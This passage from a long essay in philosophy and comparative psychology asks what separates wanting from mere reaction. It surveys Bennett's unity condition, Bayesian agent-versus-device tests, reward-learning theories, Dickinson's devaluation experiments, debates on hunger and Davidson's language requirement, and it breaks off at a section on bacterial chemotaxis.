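The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter version of Dennett's view. Chemical explanations of behaviour are deeper and potentially more precise than explanations in terms of wants, but Bennett argues that the latter can group together behaviours that have no single mechanism in common. He thinks we should ascribe wants only when they do this, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

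He imagines a sea animal that catches food by waving its tentacles and bringing them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A rule that links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so we gain nothing by adding that it wants food.

Now suppose another animal sometimes finds food by smell and sometimes by sound, and runs, swims or climbs to get it. No single stimulus or movement is common to every case. The situations are alike only in that the animal can do something to get food, or in that they resemble situations where it can. The movements are alike only in that they are likely to bring it food. We can't say what the situations or the movements have in common without mentioning food, so it is reasonable to say that the animal wants food.

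This explanation also lets us predict new behavior. If the animal detects food underground, we can expect it to dig, even if we have never seen it dig. We could not predict this from a list of the stimuli and movements we have already seen. Bennett adds that we need some reason to think the pattern is not a coincidence. One possible reason is that the animal inherited these various mechanisms because they all helped its ancestors get food. Another is that the animal learns how to get food, and may have learned to dig when we weren't watching.

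The unity condition also helps us identify mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps at flies but occasionally snaps up a bit of windblown bark. It might want flies and mistake the bark for one, or it might want anything small and dark. Dennett thought we could settle such questions only by asking what the behaviour evolved to do. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and otherwise ignores bark, it probably wants flies and made a mistake. If it only snaps at small dark things, we may have no reason to say it wants anything. Bennett's approach seems better than Dennett's, because people could tell what animals wanted long before anyone knew about evolution.

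An ordinary thermostat fails the test because one mechanism accounts for all of its behaviour. So do the detours of *Portia* spiders, if the rule about horizontal lines fully explains them. Finding a simple mechanism can therefore show that a claim about wanting is wrong, which is an advantage over a theory that lets us describe anything as wanting something. The test doesn't specify how varied the behaviour must be, and Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree. Searle could also object that the test only identifies when it is useful to talk as if an animal wants something. But if an animal pursues food in many ways, corrects its mistakes and tries new methods, it is hard to see what else wanting could require, except consciousness.

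### Agents and devices

Neither Dennett nor Bennett says how to measure which of two descriptions is better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, measure this with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a hypothesis's probability given new evidence. They consider a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to what is in front of it and to the direction of its last move. If it is an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. They start by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely and then compare how well each predicts the triangle's path.

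Suppose the triangle starts facing up a corridor. It moves up five times, reaches a wall, and moves right five times toward the magenta balloon. The other balloons are behind it. If it is an agent, there is a 1/4 chance that the magenta balloon is its goal. We don't know how often it makes mistakes, so we treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance that all ten moves are the best available is 1/11. The agent hypothesis therefore gives this path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44.

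If the triangle is a device, we don't know in advance what it does in any situation, but we can learn from each move. The first move up has a probability of 1/4, because there are four directions. The next four have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, so the probability of all five is 1/56. The wall is a new situation, so the turn to the right has a probability of 1/4. Moving right through open space is also new, so the probabilities start again at 1/4, and the last four moves have a combined probability of 1/35. Multiplying these gives the whole path a probability of 1/7,840. The path is about 178 times as likely if the triangle is an agent, so the probability that it is an agent rises from 50% to over 99%.

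The method gives the opposite answer if the triangle moves in circles or follows the walls. A few simple reactions predict every move, whereas an agent would have no reason to keep moving away from its balloon. Orseau and colleagues also tested other paths, and the odds below come from their results.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
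| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Toward one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if agents cannot change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and harder, which gives more chances to see that the triangle is not just reacting. The last two rows are more troubling, because the triangle makes the same moves in both, yet changing what we assume about agents takes it from almost certainly an agent to almost certainly a device. This doesn't show that the answer is arbitrary, since the assumption that agents never change their minds is a bad one, at least for people and animals. But it does show that a very high probability means little if neither hypothesis is realistic.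 The same problem affects the random path, where the triangle is classed as a device only because the method has no third option.

### Can we find a goal for anything?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure goal-directedness by how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They imagine a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal gives this move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score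 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because that would be just as unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this. The score also depends on which goals we consider, which is harder to fix. If we allow the goal of moving exactly as the thing already moves, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score.

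*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, we can find a goal and a set of beliefs that make its actual behaviour the only rational choice. We can simply say that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything else. The lectern was one example of this. Finding a goal that fits what something does is therefore no evidence that it wants anything. To be evidence of wanting, the goal must also be simpler than a list of the thing's movements, or unify them in the way that Bennett requires. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet determine which of the possible descriptions are better.

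In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such measurements only show how well a particular model fits a system. One of their main reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and it may or may not still want it if it has to wait until tomorrow.

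We can answer some of these questions by experiment. If the mouse runs just as fast to bread, it probably doesn't want cheese in particular. Other questions may have no answer, as Dennett and Bennett both accept. Wanting could still be a fact about the mouse, just as there is a fact about whether a cloud is overhead even though clouds have no exact edge.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that we can't find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the settings contain no information about the task, because they determine what each network does and so must differ between the two tasks, even if this program couldn't detect how.

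Larissa Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, thinks that whether a goal can matter to a creature depends more on its internal structure than on its behaviour. She describes 50 runs of simulated evolution in which creatures with at most eight simple brain parts had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the runs had produced creatures that never made a mistake. In six of these runs, the creatures' brain parts affected one another in loops, but in some of the others, signals passed only one way, from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis argues that a brain without loops is just a series of switches and that no goal could matter to it, however well it performs.

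She is right that equal success doesn't prove that two creatures are alike inside. But one of her brains with loops has only two parts that affect each other, and it is hard to believe that catching blocks matters to a pair of switches. So loops are not enough for wanting, though they might be necessary.

### Seeing purpose where there is none

Whatever wanting is, our impressions of it are unreliable. Heider and Simmel showed a film of moving shapes to a first group of 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. Most of the others described people fighting, chasing and hiding. Heider and Simmel had chosen the movements, so there was some purpose behind what the students saw, but it was the experimenters' purpose and not the shapes'.

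Training reduces this tendency without removing it. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked 80 scientists to judge explanations such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Those who had to answer within about three seconds accepted roughly 29% of the unjustified explanations, while those who could take their time accepted 15%. Some scientists may have read "so that" as "with the result that", and believing that oxygen has a purpose is not the same as believing that trees want to help animals. Still, the effect of hurrying suggests that rejecting explanations that appeal to purpose takes effort.

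A film that David Rogers made in the 1950s shows how this can mislead us about cells. A neutrophil, a kind of white blood cell, pushes between red blood cells after a bacterium and eventually swallows it. The neutrophil follows chemicals that spread from the bacterium. The bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, can't swim and moves only because the fluid and other cells push it around, yet it seems to dodge and flee. Both cells' movements look equally deliberate, so we can't tell from watching them which cell, if either, is trying to do anything.

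### Can a neuron prefer something?

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "prefers" vertical lines, meaning that it fires faster when the animal sees them. Most philosophers would take this as a metaphor. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues that scientists use words such as "prefer" and "decide" literally, and in the same sense, for people, neurons and bacteria. Part of her evidence is that the same mathematical models fit very different cases. For example, psychologists developed a model of quick decisions in people, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. The same model fits fruit flies choosing between smells. Figdor thinks we should let such discoveries change our idea of deciding, instead of treating the human case as the standard.

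Figdor is right that we shouldn't assume that only people decide. But a shared equation isn't enough to show that other things decide too, since a thermostat and a marble in syrup can also share one. Figdor could reply that the equation for the thermostat and the marble is not a model of deciding, but she would then have to say what, besides its mathematics, makes something a model of deciding.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject this way of talking about neurons. They argue that psychological words apply only to whole creatures, so saying that a brain or a neuron decides is meaningless rather than false. An aeroplane needs its engine to fly, but the engine itself doesn't fly. We judge what people want by what they say and do, and a neuron can't reach for anything or turn it down.

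This objection works much better against neurons than against bacteria, because a bacterium is a whole organism rather than part of one, and it moves around and feeds itself. To exclude bacteria, Bennett and Hacker need another idea, which they take from Wittgenstein, that these words apply only to human beings and to things that behave like them. This leaves open how similar the behaviour has to be, the question Jonathan Bennett's test tries to answer.

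They also go too far in calling such statements meaningless. A neuroscientist can check whether a neuron prefers vertical lines by counting how often it fires, and her colleagues know what she means. But it would be a mistake to say that the neuron fires faster *because* it prefers vertical lines. In her sense of the word, the preference is just the faster firing, so it can't also be the cause.

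## What separates a desire from a reaction?

A desire helps to cause behaviour, but so does the stretched muscle that makes a leg kick when a doctor taps below the knee. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several tests for telling desires from reactions. The tests range in strictness from one that a worm with 302 neurons passes to one that no animal except humans passes.

### Weighing one need against another

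In *The Lower Bounds of Desire*, Shevlin (2017) argues that animals without beliefs might still have basic desires, perhaps through sensations such as hunger and thirst. He finds motivational trade-off the most promising sign of desire. An animal makes this kind of trade-off when it puts up with more of something bad to get more of something good, whereas a simple reflex happens regardless of what else the animal could gain or lose.

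Rats make such trade-offs smoothly. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment by Balasko and Cabanac in which thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter. From this, the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of warmth and sweetness they hadn't tried.

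The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, does something similar. In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans* (2016), Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues placed worms, ten at a time, inside a ring of concentrated fructose one centimetre across. Fructose at this strength can kill a worm by drawing water out of it. Outside the ring were two drops of diacetyl, a chemical that smells like food to the worms. The researchers counted how many worms left the ring within 15 minutes.

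At a fructose concentration of 2 moles per litre, about 30% of the worms left when there was no food odour, and 80% left when there was. Mutants without the receptor for diacetyl showed no such increase. At 3 moles per litre, almost no well-fed worms left, even with the odour. Fifteen minutes without food did not change this, but more worms left after an hour without food, and still more after five hours.

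Ghosh and colleagues also worked out part of the mechanism. A pair of neurons called ASH detects the fructose. In a well-fed worm, another pair called RIM releases tyramine, a chemical that makes ASH more sensitive. Hunger suppresses this signal, so the fructose affects a hungry worm less. Mutants that couldn't make tyramine crossed the stronger ring readily to reach the odour, but they avoided it as much as other worms did when there was no odour.

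The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs objects that once biologists know the circuit, the "trade-off" reduces to a single inhibitory synapse. He criticises the use of trade-offs as evidence of sentience, but the objection applies to desire too. He compares the worm with a male fruit fly, in which rising dopamine during courtship gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. The fly keeps courting despite danger, but Brembs doesn't think it has weighed the danger against the chance of mating.

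"A single inhibitory synapse" describes the worm poorly, because RIM has no synapse onto ASH, and the tyramine spreads between the cells and strengthens ASH instead of inhibiting it. The circuit looks more complicated still in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When a worm has gone without food, a signal from its gut makes another pair of neurons sensitive to the odour diacetyl. These neurons release serotonin, which draws the worm toward the odour. A gut infection cancelled the effect of hunger, so infected worms that had fasted crossed a glycerol barrier about as rarely as well-fed ones. Yet infected worms responded normally to the odour alone and to the barrier alone.

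Brembs is still right that a very simple rule could produce the behaviour. Suppose a worm crosses whenever the odour's strength is greater than *b* times the barrier's concentration. An engineer could build this from two sensors and a dial that sets *b*. With an odour of 4 and *b* at 1.5, the worm crosses at a concentration of 2, because 1.5 × 2 is 3, and stays put at a concentration of 3, because 1.5 × 3 is 4.5. If hunger lowers *b* to 1.2, it crosses at 3 as well, because 1.2 × 3 is 3.6.

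But a trade-off is still a trade-off when we can explain how it works. Something in a rat's brain must also combine warmth and sweetness, and tracing every synapse involved wouldn't prove that the rat had no desires. Whether an animal has desires depends on the kind of mechanism involved. Brown and Birch point out that the worm apparently just adds up attractive and aversive signals, and that nothing suggests it represents food as distinct from the smell of food. In Ghosh's experiment, there was no food outside the ring.

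Bumblebees are a harder case because they make trade-offs from memory. In experiments by Matilda Gibbons and others, feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution, and feeders of another colour held either the same solution or a weaker one. When the researchers heated the 40% feeders, most bees avoided them if the alternative was just as sweet, but most put up with the heat if the alternative was much weaker. The bees couldn't taste the sugar before they landed, so they must have relied on what they had learned about the colours.

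In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, a critique, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda accept that the bees used memory but dispute that they weighed heat against sugar flexibly. If heat took a fixed amount off a feeder's appeal, a rule like the worm's would be enough. If the weighing was flexible, the effect of heat should depend on how much sugar is at stake, which would show up as a statistical interaction. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues reply in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* that their critics tested the wrong statistical model and that the right one does show an interaction (*p* = 0.033). Read and Nityananda (2026) still disagree in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*. Because the result depends on the choice of model, it is weak evidence of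 flexible weighing. The use of memory is better established and matters more here, because a bee that chooses by what it remembers isn't just reacting to the heat or sugar in front of it.

### Ranking actions by expected value

The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls the simplest kind of control a detection system, which produces one response to one cue. When hair cells on a cockroach detect a gust of air, for example, the cockroach runs. This works well enough as long as predators cause enough of the gusts. A detection system fails when its cue becomes unreliable, as happened to moths when people began to light candles. Sterelny thinks unreliable cues favour animals that combine several sources of information and have several possible responses. Such animals may evolve the beginnings of belief, lasting inner records of how things are that can guide many different actions. He calls these records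 decoupled representations.

Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, doubts that detection systems are as common as Sterelny supposes. He argues that even very simple organisms head for the best overall place available, given several features of their surroundings that often favor different places. If so, organisms may have been doing some sort of weighing for about as long as they have been able to move.

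Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* starts from desires, whereas most work in this area tries to explain the origin of beliefs. A dog cannot walk and scratch itself with the same leg at the same time, so something in its nervous system has to choose between them. A fixed hierarchy of reflexes could do that, but Spurrett argues that an animal will usually do better if it ranks the available actions by their expected value, because actions differ in their benefits and drawbacks, and both change with the animal's condition. When it is short of water, actions that lead to water should move up the ranking. He uses "preferences" to mean the inner states that rank actions this way and cause the animal's choices, not just a pattern in those choices. Some direct evidence for such states comes from brain circuits that control where the eyes turn next, in which the activity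 for each possible target rises with the reward the animal has learned to expect from looking there.

Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. His evidence is a method from computer science called model-free reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out which actions pay without building any model of its surroundings. For each action in each situation, the learner stores a value. After acting, it updates that value:

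new value = old value + *α* × (reward + value of the best action in the next situation − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive if things turned out better than the learner expected and negative if they turned out worse. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience changes the stored value. (Most versions also discount later rewards, which this one leaves out.)

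Suppose a thirsty animal comes to a fork. The left path leads to a pool, where a drink is worth 10, and the right path leads to juicy leaves. The animal has learned that turning right is worth 4 but knows nothing about the left path. For four trips a fallen tree blocks the right path, so the animal has to turn left. Its learning rate is 0.5.

| After trip | Value of turning left at the fork | Value of drinking at the pool |
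|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.875 | 9.375 |

On the first trip, the value of drinking rises from 0 to 0.5 × 10, or 5. The value of turning left stays at 0, because the animal didn't yet expect anything from the pool when it turned. On the second trip, the turn leads to a situation worth 5, so its value rises by half of that, to 2.5. After the third trip, turning left is worth more than turning right, and when the tree is gone the animal will go left.

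The animal now has a preference, but it has no stored information that the left path leads to water. Spurrett concludes that preferences can be useful without anything like a belief. It is hard to imagine beliefs being useful without preferences, since information that never affects what an animal does is no use to it. He presents this as a possible history, not a proof of what happened. He notes that sea slugs can do some reinforcement learning, though nobody has found behaviour in them that requires decoupled representations.

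*C. elegans* also seems to do well on this test, at least judging by its choices alone. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) titled their paper *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, where "as if" is an important qualification. Brown and Birch mention other experiments in which the worm's few odour-detecting neurons interfere with one another, making its choices inconsistent, although people's choices are often inconsistent too.

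The animal at the fork has to register that it is at the fork and that it is thirsty, but Spurrett argues that it doesn't need beliefs to do this. He says that telling one present situation from another is not enough for belief, because a belief has to be able to guide behaviour when the thing it is about is absent. This seems right, though he concedes that learning programs often get more help than they appear to. A program that learns chess, for instance, usually receives the exact position of every piece and never has to recognise a bishop.

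A more serious difficulty is that the preference isn't clearly *for* anything. The animal attaches the value 6.875 to turning left, not to water. Suppose the pool dries up after the fourth trip. On the next trip the value of turning left rises to about 8.1, because the animal makes the turn before it finds the pool empty. Over the following three trips the value falls to 6.4, 4.4 and 2.8, so the animal walks to an empty pool four times before it tries the leaves. If someone instead carried the animal to the empty pool after the fourth trip, the value of drinking would fall, but turning left would still be worth 6.875 until the animal next took that path. An animal that turned left because it wanted water would have no reason to do so once it knew the water was gone.

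### Learning from reward

According to Timothy Schroeder's theory, desires drive reward-based learning. The animal at the fork stores values for turns, but water produces the learning. If the animal represents water in some way, and getting it triggers the learning signal, then on this theory the animal wants water.

Schroeder later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly. Their definition, quoted in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024), is that to want something for its own sake is "to constitute" it "as a reward". In their technical sense, something is a reward if it triggers this kind of learning, whether or not the person made any effort to get it. Their example is Juan, a beginner at dancing, whose partner smiles when he steps back as she steps forward. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to repeat the step. In that case he wanted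 the smile, or more probably the approval it expressed. He still wants approval when he is asleep, because his reward system is still organised to respond to it in this way.

One attraction of the theory is that it handles a case that counts against the view that a desire is just a disposition to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, and Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because a radio coming on is not a reward for him. But Pober notes that one could change the story so that the man's reward system produces the right signal and nothing else about him is different. It isn't obvious that this would turn his compulsion into a desire.

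Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both the reward that has just arrived and the reward it predicts will come next, and the learning signal comes from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the tracking of received reward, while Pober identifies them with the prediction. He describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. At a dinner party she tries one out of politeness and loves it. If desires depended on what turns out to be rewarding, Marge would apparently have wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's version, she starts to want them when her reward system starts to predict reward from them, which sounds more natural. A defender of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory could say that Marge always wanted a certain savoury taste and only discovered at the party that frog legs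 have it.

The difference matters for addiction. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the reward systems of people with an addiction persistently predict too much reward from the drug. Pober's theory counts this as a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory counts it only as a faulty prediction, so on their theory the person isn't acting on what they want for its own sake.

A worry about all such theories is that they define desire by one of its later effects. If an injury this afternoon destroyed someone's capacity for reward learning, they would presumably still want dinner this evening. Schroeder could again reply that everyday ideas don't settle what desire is, but the intuition is quite strong.

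Fred Dretske required learning for a different reason. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he asked when the *content* of an inner state, what the state is about, helps to explain what an animal does. Some moths turn away when they hear the cries of a hunting bat. A state in the moth's nervous system indicates a bat and causes the turn. But each moth has this wiring because of its genes, and it would turn even if the cries no longer had anything to do with bats. Dretske thought selection explains why so many moths have this wiring today, but not why any one moth behaves as it does.

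A rat that learns to press a lever for food is different. Its nervous system changed because pressing led to food, and that past result is part of the reason it presses now. For Dretske, the most basic desire for food is an inner state that makes food work as a reward. This desire explains the pressing because pressing brought that reward in the rat's own past. Millikan and Papineau, by contrast, hold that natural selection can give an inner state its purpose.

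Dretske's requirement has an odd consequence for newborn animals. A foal gets up soon after birth and searches for its mother's milk. On his view, a desire for milk can't cause the first search, but it may cause later ones after a few successful feeds, even though the foal has changed very little. Dretske could accept this and say that the first search is instinctive and later ones come from desire. But it seems strange that watching the foal or examining its brain might not settle whether it wants milk now, because the answer also depends on how its brain came to be that way.

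### Outcome value and the link between action and outcome

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed two laboratory tests for telling a desire from a reaction, which he and Cecilia Heyes set out in 1990. If a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food, then changing either the want or the belief should change how much it presses. The rat should press less if the food loses its value to it, and its pressing should also depend on whether pressing really produces the food.

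Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the first condition in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then they took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When they put the lever back, it no longer produced pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

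Both groups had been ill, so general sickness doesn't explain the difference between them. No pellets arrived in the final test, so the rats couldn't discover by pressing that the lever now brought something nasty. They apparently had to combine two things they had learned at different times: that pressing brought this kind of pellet, and that this kind of pellet was now bad. The animal at the fork can't do this, because the value it gives an action changes only when it performs that action.

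A later experiment by Dickinson and others suggests that the rats weren't simply avoiding a lever that had become unpleasant by association with the pellets. Rats were trained to push a single pole in one direction for one food and in the opposite direction for another. When one of the foods lost its value, the rats pushed less often in that direction. A dislike of the pole would have reduced pushes in both directions.

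Rats don't always pass this test. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Making the pellets unpleasant reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. After enough practice, pressing had apparently become a habit that no longer depended on whether the rat liked the food. An animal can therefore make the same movement out of desire at first and out of habit later, and no one could tell which just by watching it.

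The second condition, the link between action and outcome, rules out some behaviour that looks like a clear case of wanting. A hungry chick that sees its food cup runs to it. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. If a chick one metre from the cup walked half a metre toward it, the cup moved back a metre and ended up a metre and a half away. If the chick instead walked one metre away, the cup followed for two metres and reached it.

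The chicks kept running after the cup, which drove it away. If they had been running because it got them closer to food, they should have stopped when it had the opposite effect. They seem to have been responding to the sight of the cup, regardless of where running got them. Nobody would have noticed this in an ordinary farmyard, where running toward a cup brings a chick closer to it.

A rat pressing a lever for water is a better candidate for desire, because its pressing depends on whether it makes water more likely. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press for water, then made water just as likely to come when they didn't press. They still got water after some presses, but they pressed much less. In *Motivation Explained*, Rolls similarly reserves "motivation" for behaviour directed at goals that an animal can learn new actions to obtain, which excludes simple approach responses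 and movements toward or away from a stimulus.

Hershberger's chicks may have wanted the food but been unable to suppress an instinct to approach it. Similarly, people who try to ride a bicycle with reversed steering keep turning the handlebars the wrong way, even though they want to stay upright and someone has explained the problem. Passing Dickinson's tests is good evidence that a desire is producing a particular action, but failing them shows only that the action doesn't come from a desire in the way one might have thought. The animal may have other ways to show what it wants.

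### Is hunger a desire?

Devaluation experiments raised a doubt about whether hunger is a desire, though it seems to be the plainest example of one in any animal. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had eaten that food while hungry before this test. The other rats pressed no more than rats that weren't hungry, even though they knew what the lever did and badly needed to eat.

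Hunger makes a rat work harder for a food only after the rat has found out how good that food is when it is hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. The same holds in reverse, since rats that had only ever eaten a food when hungry kept pressing for it when they were full. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a parallel in the author's own children, who become grumpy rather than hungry when they miss a meal and are astonished at the first bite to discover how much they wanted food.

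Butlin's *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) uses such experiments to argue that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. A rat that desired the pellets and knew how to get them would press the lever. Hunger acts less directly, by changing how rewarding the pellets are when the rat eats them, and the rat acquires a stronger desire for them as a result. Butlin counts this sharp separation of drives from desires as an advantage of his account over Schroeder's theory.

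Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, thinks hunger is a desire to eat. He calls it underived, because nobody reasons their way to it from a more general desire, and pure, because it doesn't depend on any other mental state. A dog can eat from its bowl without wanting to restore its energy reserves or knowing that eating will do so. Stomach pangs are not part of hunger either, since people are often hungry at mealtimes without them.

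Matthen concludes from three cases that hunger, unlike a reflex, works by giving a person a reason to eat, which she can weigh against other reasons. In the first case, she has had only a coffee all morning, notices that she is hungry, and eats. In the second, she is too absorbed in a difficult paper to notice her hunger, and doesn't eat. In the third, she notices it but puts off lunch because she has to examine a doctoral student. A reflex would happen whether or not she was paying attention, and she couldn't postpone it for an appointment. Hunger also helps her to learn. If she is hungry in a strange city and happens to find good food in a back street, she is more likely to go down that street the next time she is hungry there.

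Schroeder suggested that hunger derives from a standing desire, located in the hypothalamus, to keep the body's energy at a set level. Matthen answers that the food itself, rather than the later rise in blood sugar, rewards a hungry rat. Hunger is also not just a detector of low energy, since people get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, and when they wrongly believe their last meal was small. Matthen thinks hunger follows a strategy for keeping up the body's reserves in advance and corresponds to no single fact about the body.

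Matthen attributes his disagreement with Butlin and Schroeder to their different definitions of a derived desire, but Balleine's rats seem to be a problem for him whatever the definition. They were hungry and had learned that pressing brought food. If hunger were by itself a desire to eat, that should have been enough to make them press more, but it wasn't. Matthen's own examples don't help, because they are about adults who have eaten thousands of meals while hungry and have already learned what food is worth to them in that state.

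He could point out that hunger did immediately make the rats go to the food tray more often, even those that had never eaten the food when hungry. A later experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found the same kind of effect with salt. Whenever a certain lever appeared, rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a condition they had never been in before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they could learn that salt would now taste good.

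So a bodily need can immediately change what an animal approaches, but it changes what the animal will do to get something only after some experience. Nibbling the lever didn't bring any salt, and would fail Dickinson's second test just as the chicks' running did. This supports Butlin's distinction, at least for rats. It also suggests that hunger does motivate directly, as Matthen says, but only approaching and eating food, not every action the animal knows will lead to food.

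### Must a creature have language?

Donald Davidson set the strictest requirement. According to Pollon, Davidson held in 1982 that nonhuman animals lack the mental states that produce actions, because those states require language.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that a creature must have beliefs to have desires. Nobody can want to catch a cat without having some beliefs about cats. To have a belief, he thought, a creature must understand that the belief might be false. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, which for Davidson means that he is aware of a contrast between what he believed and what is true. Davidson thought a creature could grasp that contrast only by communicating with others about a world they share.

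Davidson also discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak when the cat has gone up a maple. People naturally say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden and the one the cat climbed last week, does the dog believe the cat is in the oldest tree, or in the one it climbed last week? Davidson thought nothing could settle this without language, and he doubted that the dog had a belief at all.

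But as with the mouse and the cheese, the dog can be looking for the cat even if some questions about exactly what it has in mind have no answer. The argument from surprise is also doubtful. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, a rat's brain registers the difference and the rat changes its behaviour. Davidson would have said that this isn't surprise, because the rat has no thought about its own expectation. He may be right, but the rat can still be wrong and correct itself, and it isn't clear why it should also need to understand that it was wrong. Davidson's condition would also mean that a one-year-old who reaches past a spoon for a biscuit doesn't want the biscuit.

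The table turns these proposals into tests for any organism. The order is only rough because the tests measure different things. For example, an organism could learn from reward without showing any trade-off that an experimenter has thought to look for.

| Test | What to do | What passes | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off (Shevlin) | Vary a benefit, a danger and the organism's need, and see whether each changes how much danger it accepts | Rats and *C. elegans*; bumblebees, though critics dispute how flexibly | Whether two simple reactions are competing |
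| Ranking by expected value (Spurrett) | Offer several actions that it can't do at once, and look for an inner state that tracks their value and causes the choice | Animals that learn by reinforcement, probably including sea slugs | What the preference is for |
| Reward learning (Schroeder, Arpaly, Dretske) | See whether getting the thing makes it repeat whatever it did to get it | Rats and people; sea slugs, if they represent what rewards them | Whether the behaviour has since become a habit |
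| Outcome value (Dickinson) | Make the outcome worse in a separate place, then test the action without the outcome | Rats after moderate training, but not after long training | Whether the organism feels anything |
| Link between action and outcome (Dickinson) | Make the action useless or counterproductive, and see whether it stops | Rats pressing a lever, but not Hershberger's chicks | Whether the organism wants the outcome but can't suppress an instinct |
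| Drive or desire (Butlin) | Create a need it has not had before, and see whether it works harder at once for something that would meet the need | Rats that have already eaten the food when hungry, but not those that haven't | Whether the need is itself a desire, as Matthen thinks |
| Language (Davidson) | See whether it can tell others what it wants and recognise that it was mistaken | People, but not babies | Why wanting should require talking |

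## Does a bacterium that swims toward food want it?

*Escherichia coli* is a good organism for these tests because biologists know almost every step by which a chemical outside the cell affects its movement. This gut bacterium is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system. Yet it swims toward many sugars and amino acids and away from many harmful substances, which biologists call chemotaxis.

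### Runs and tumbles

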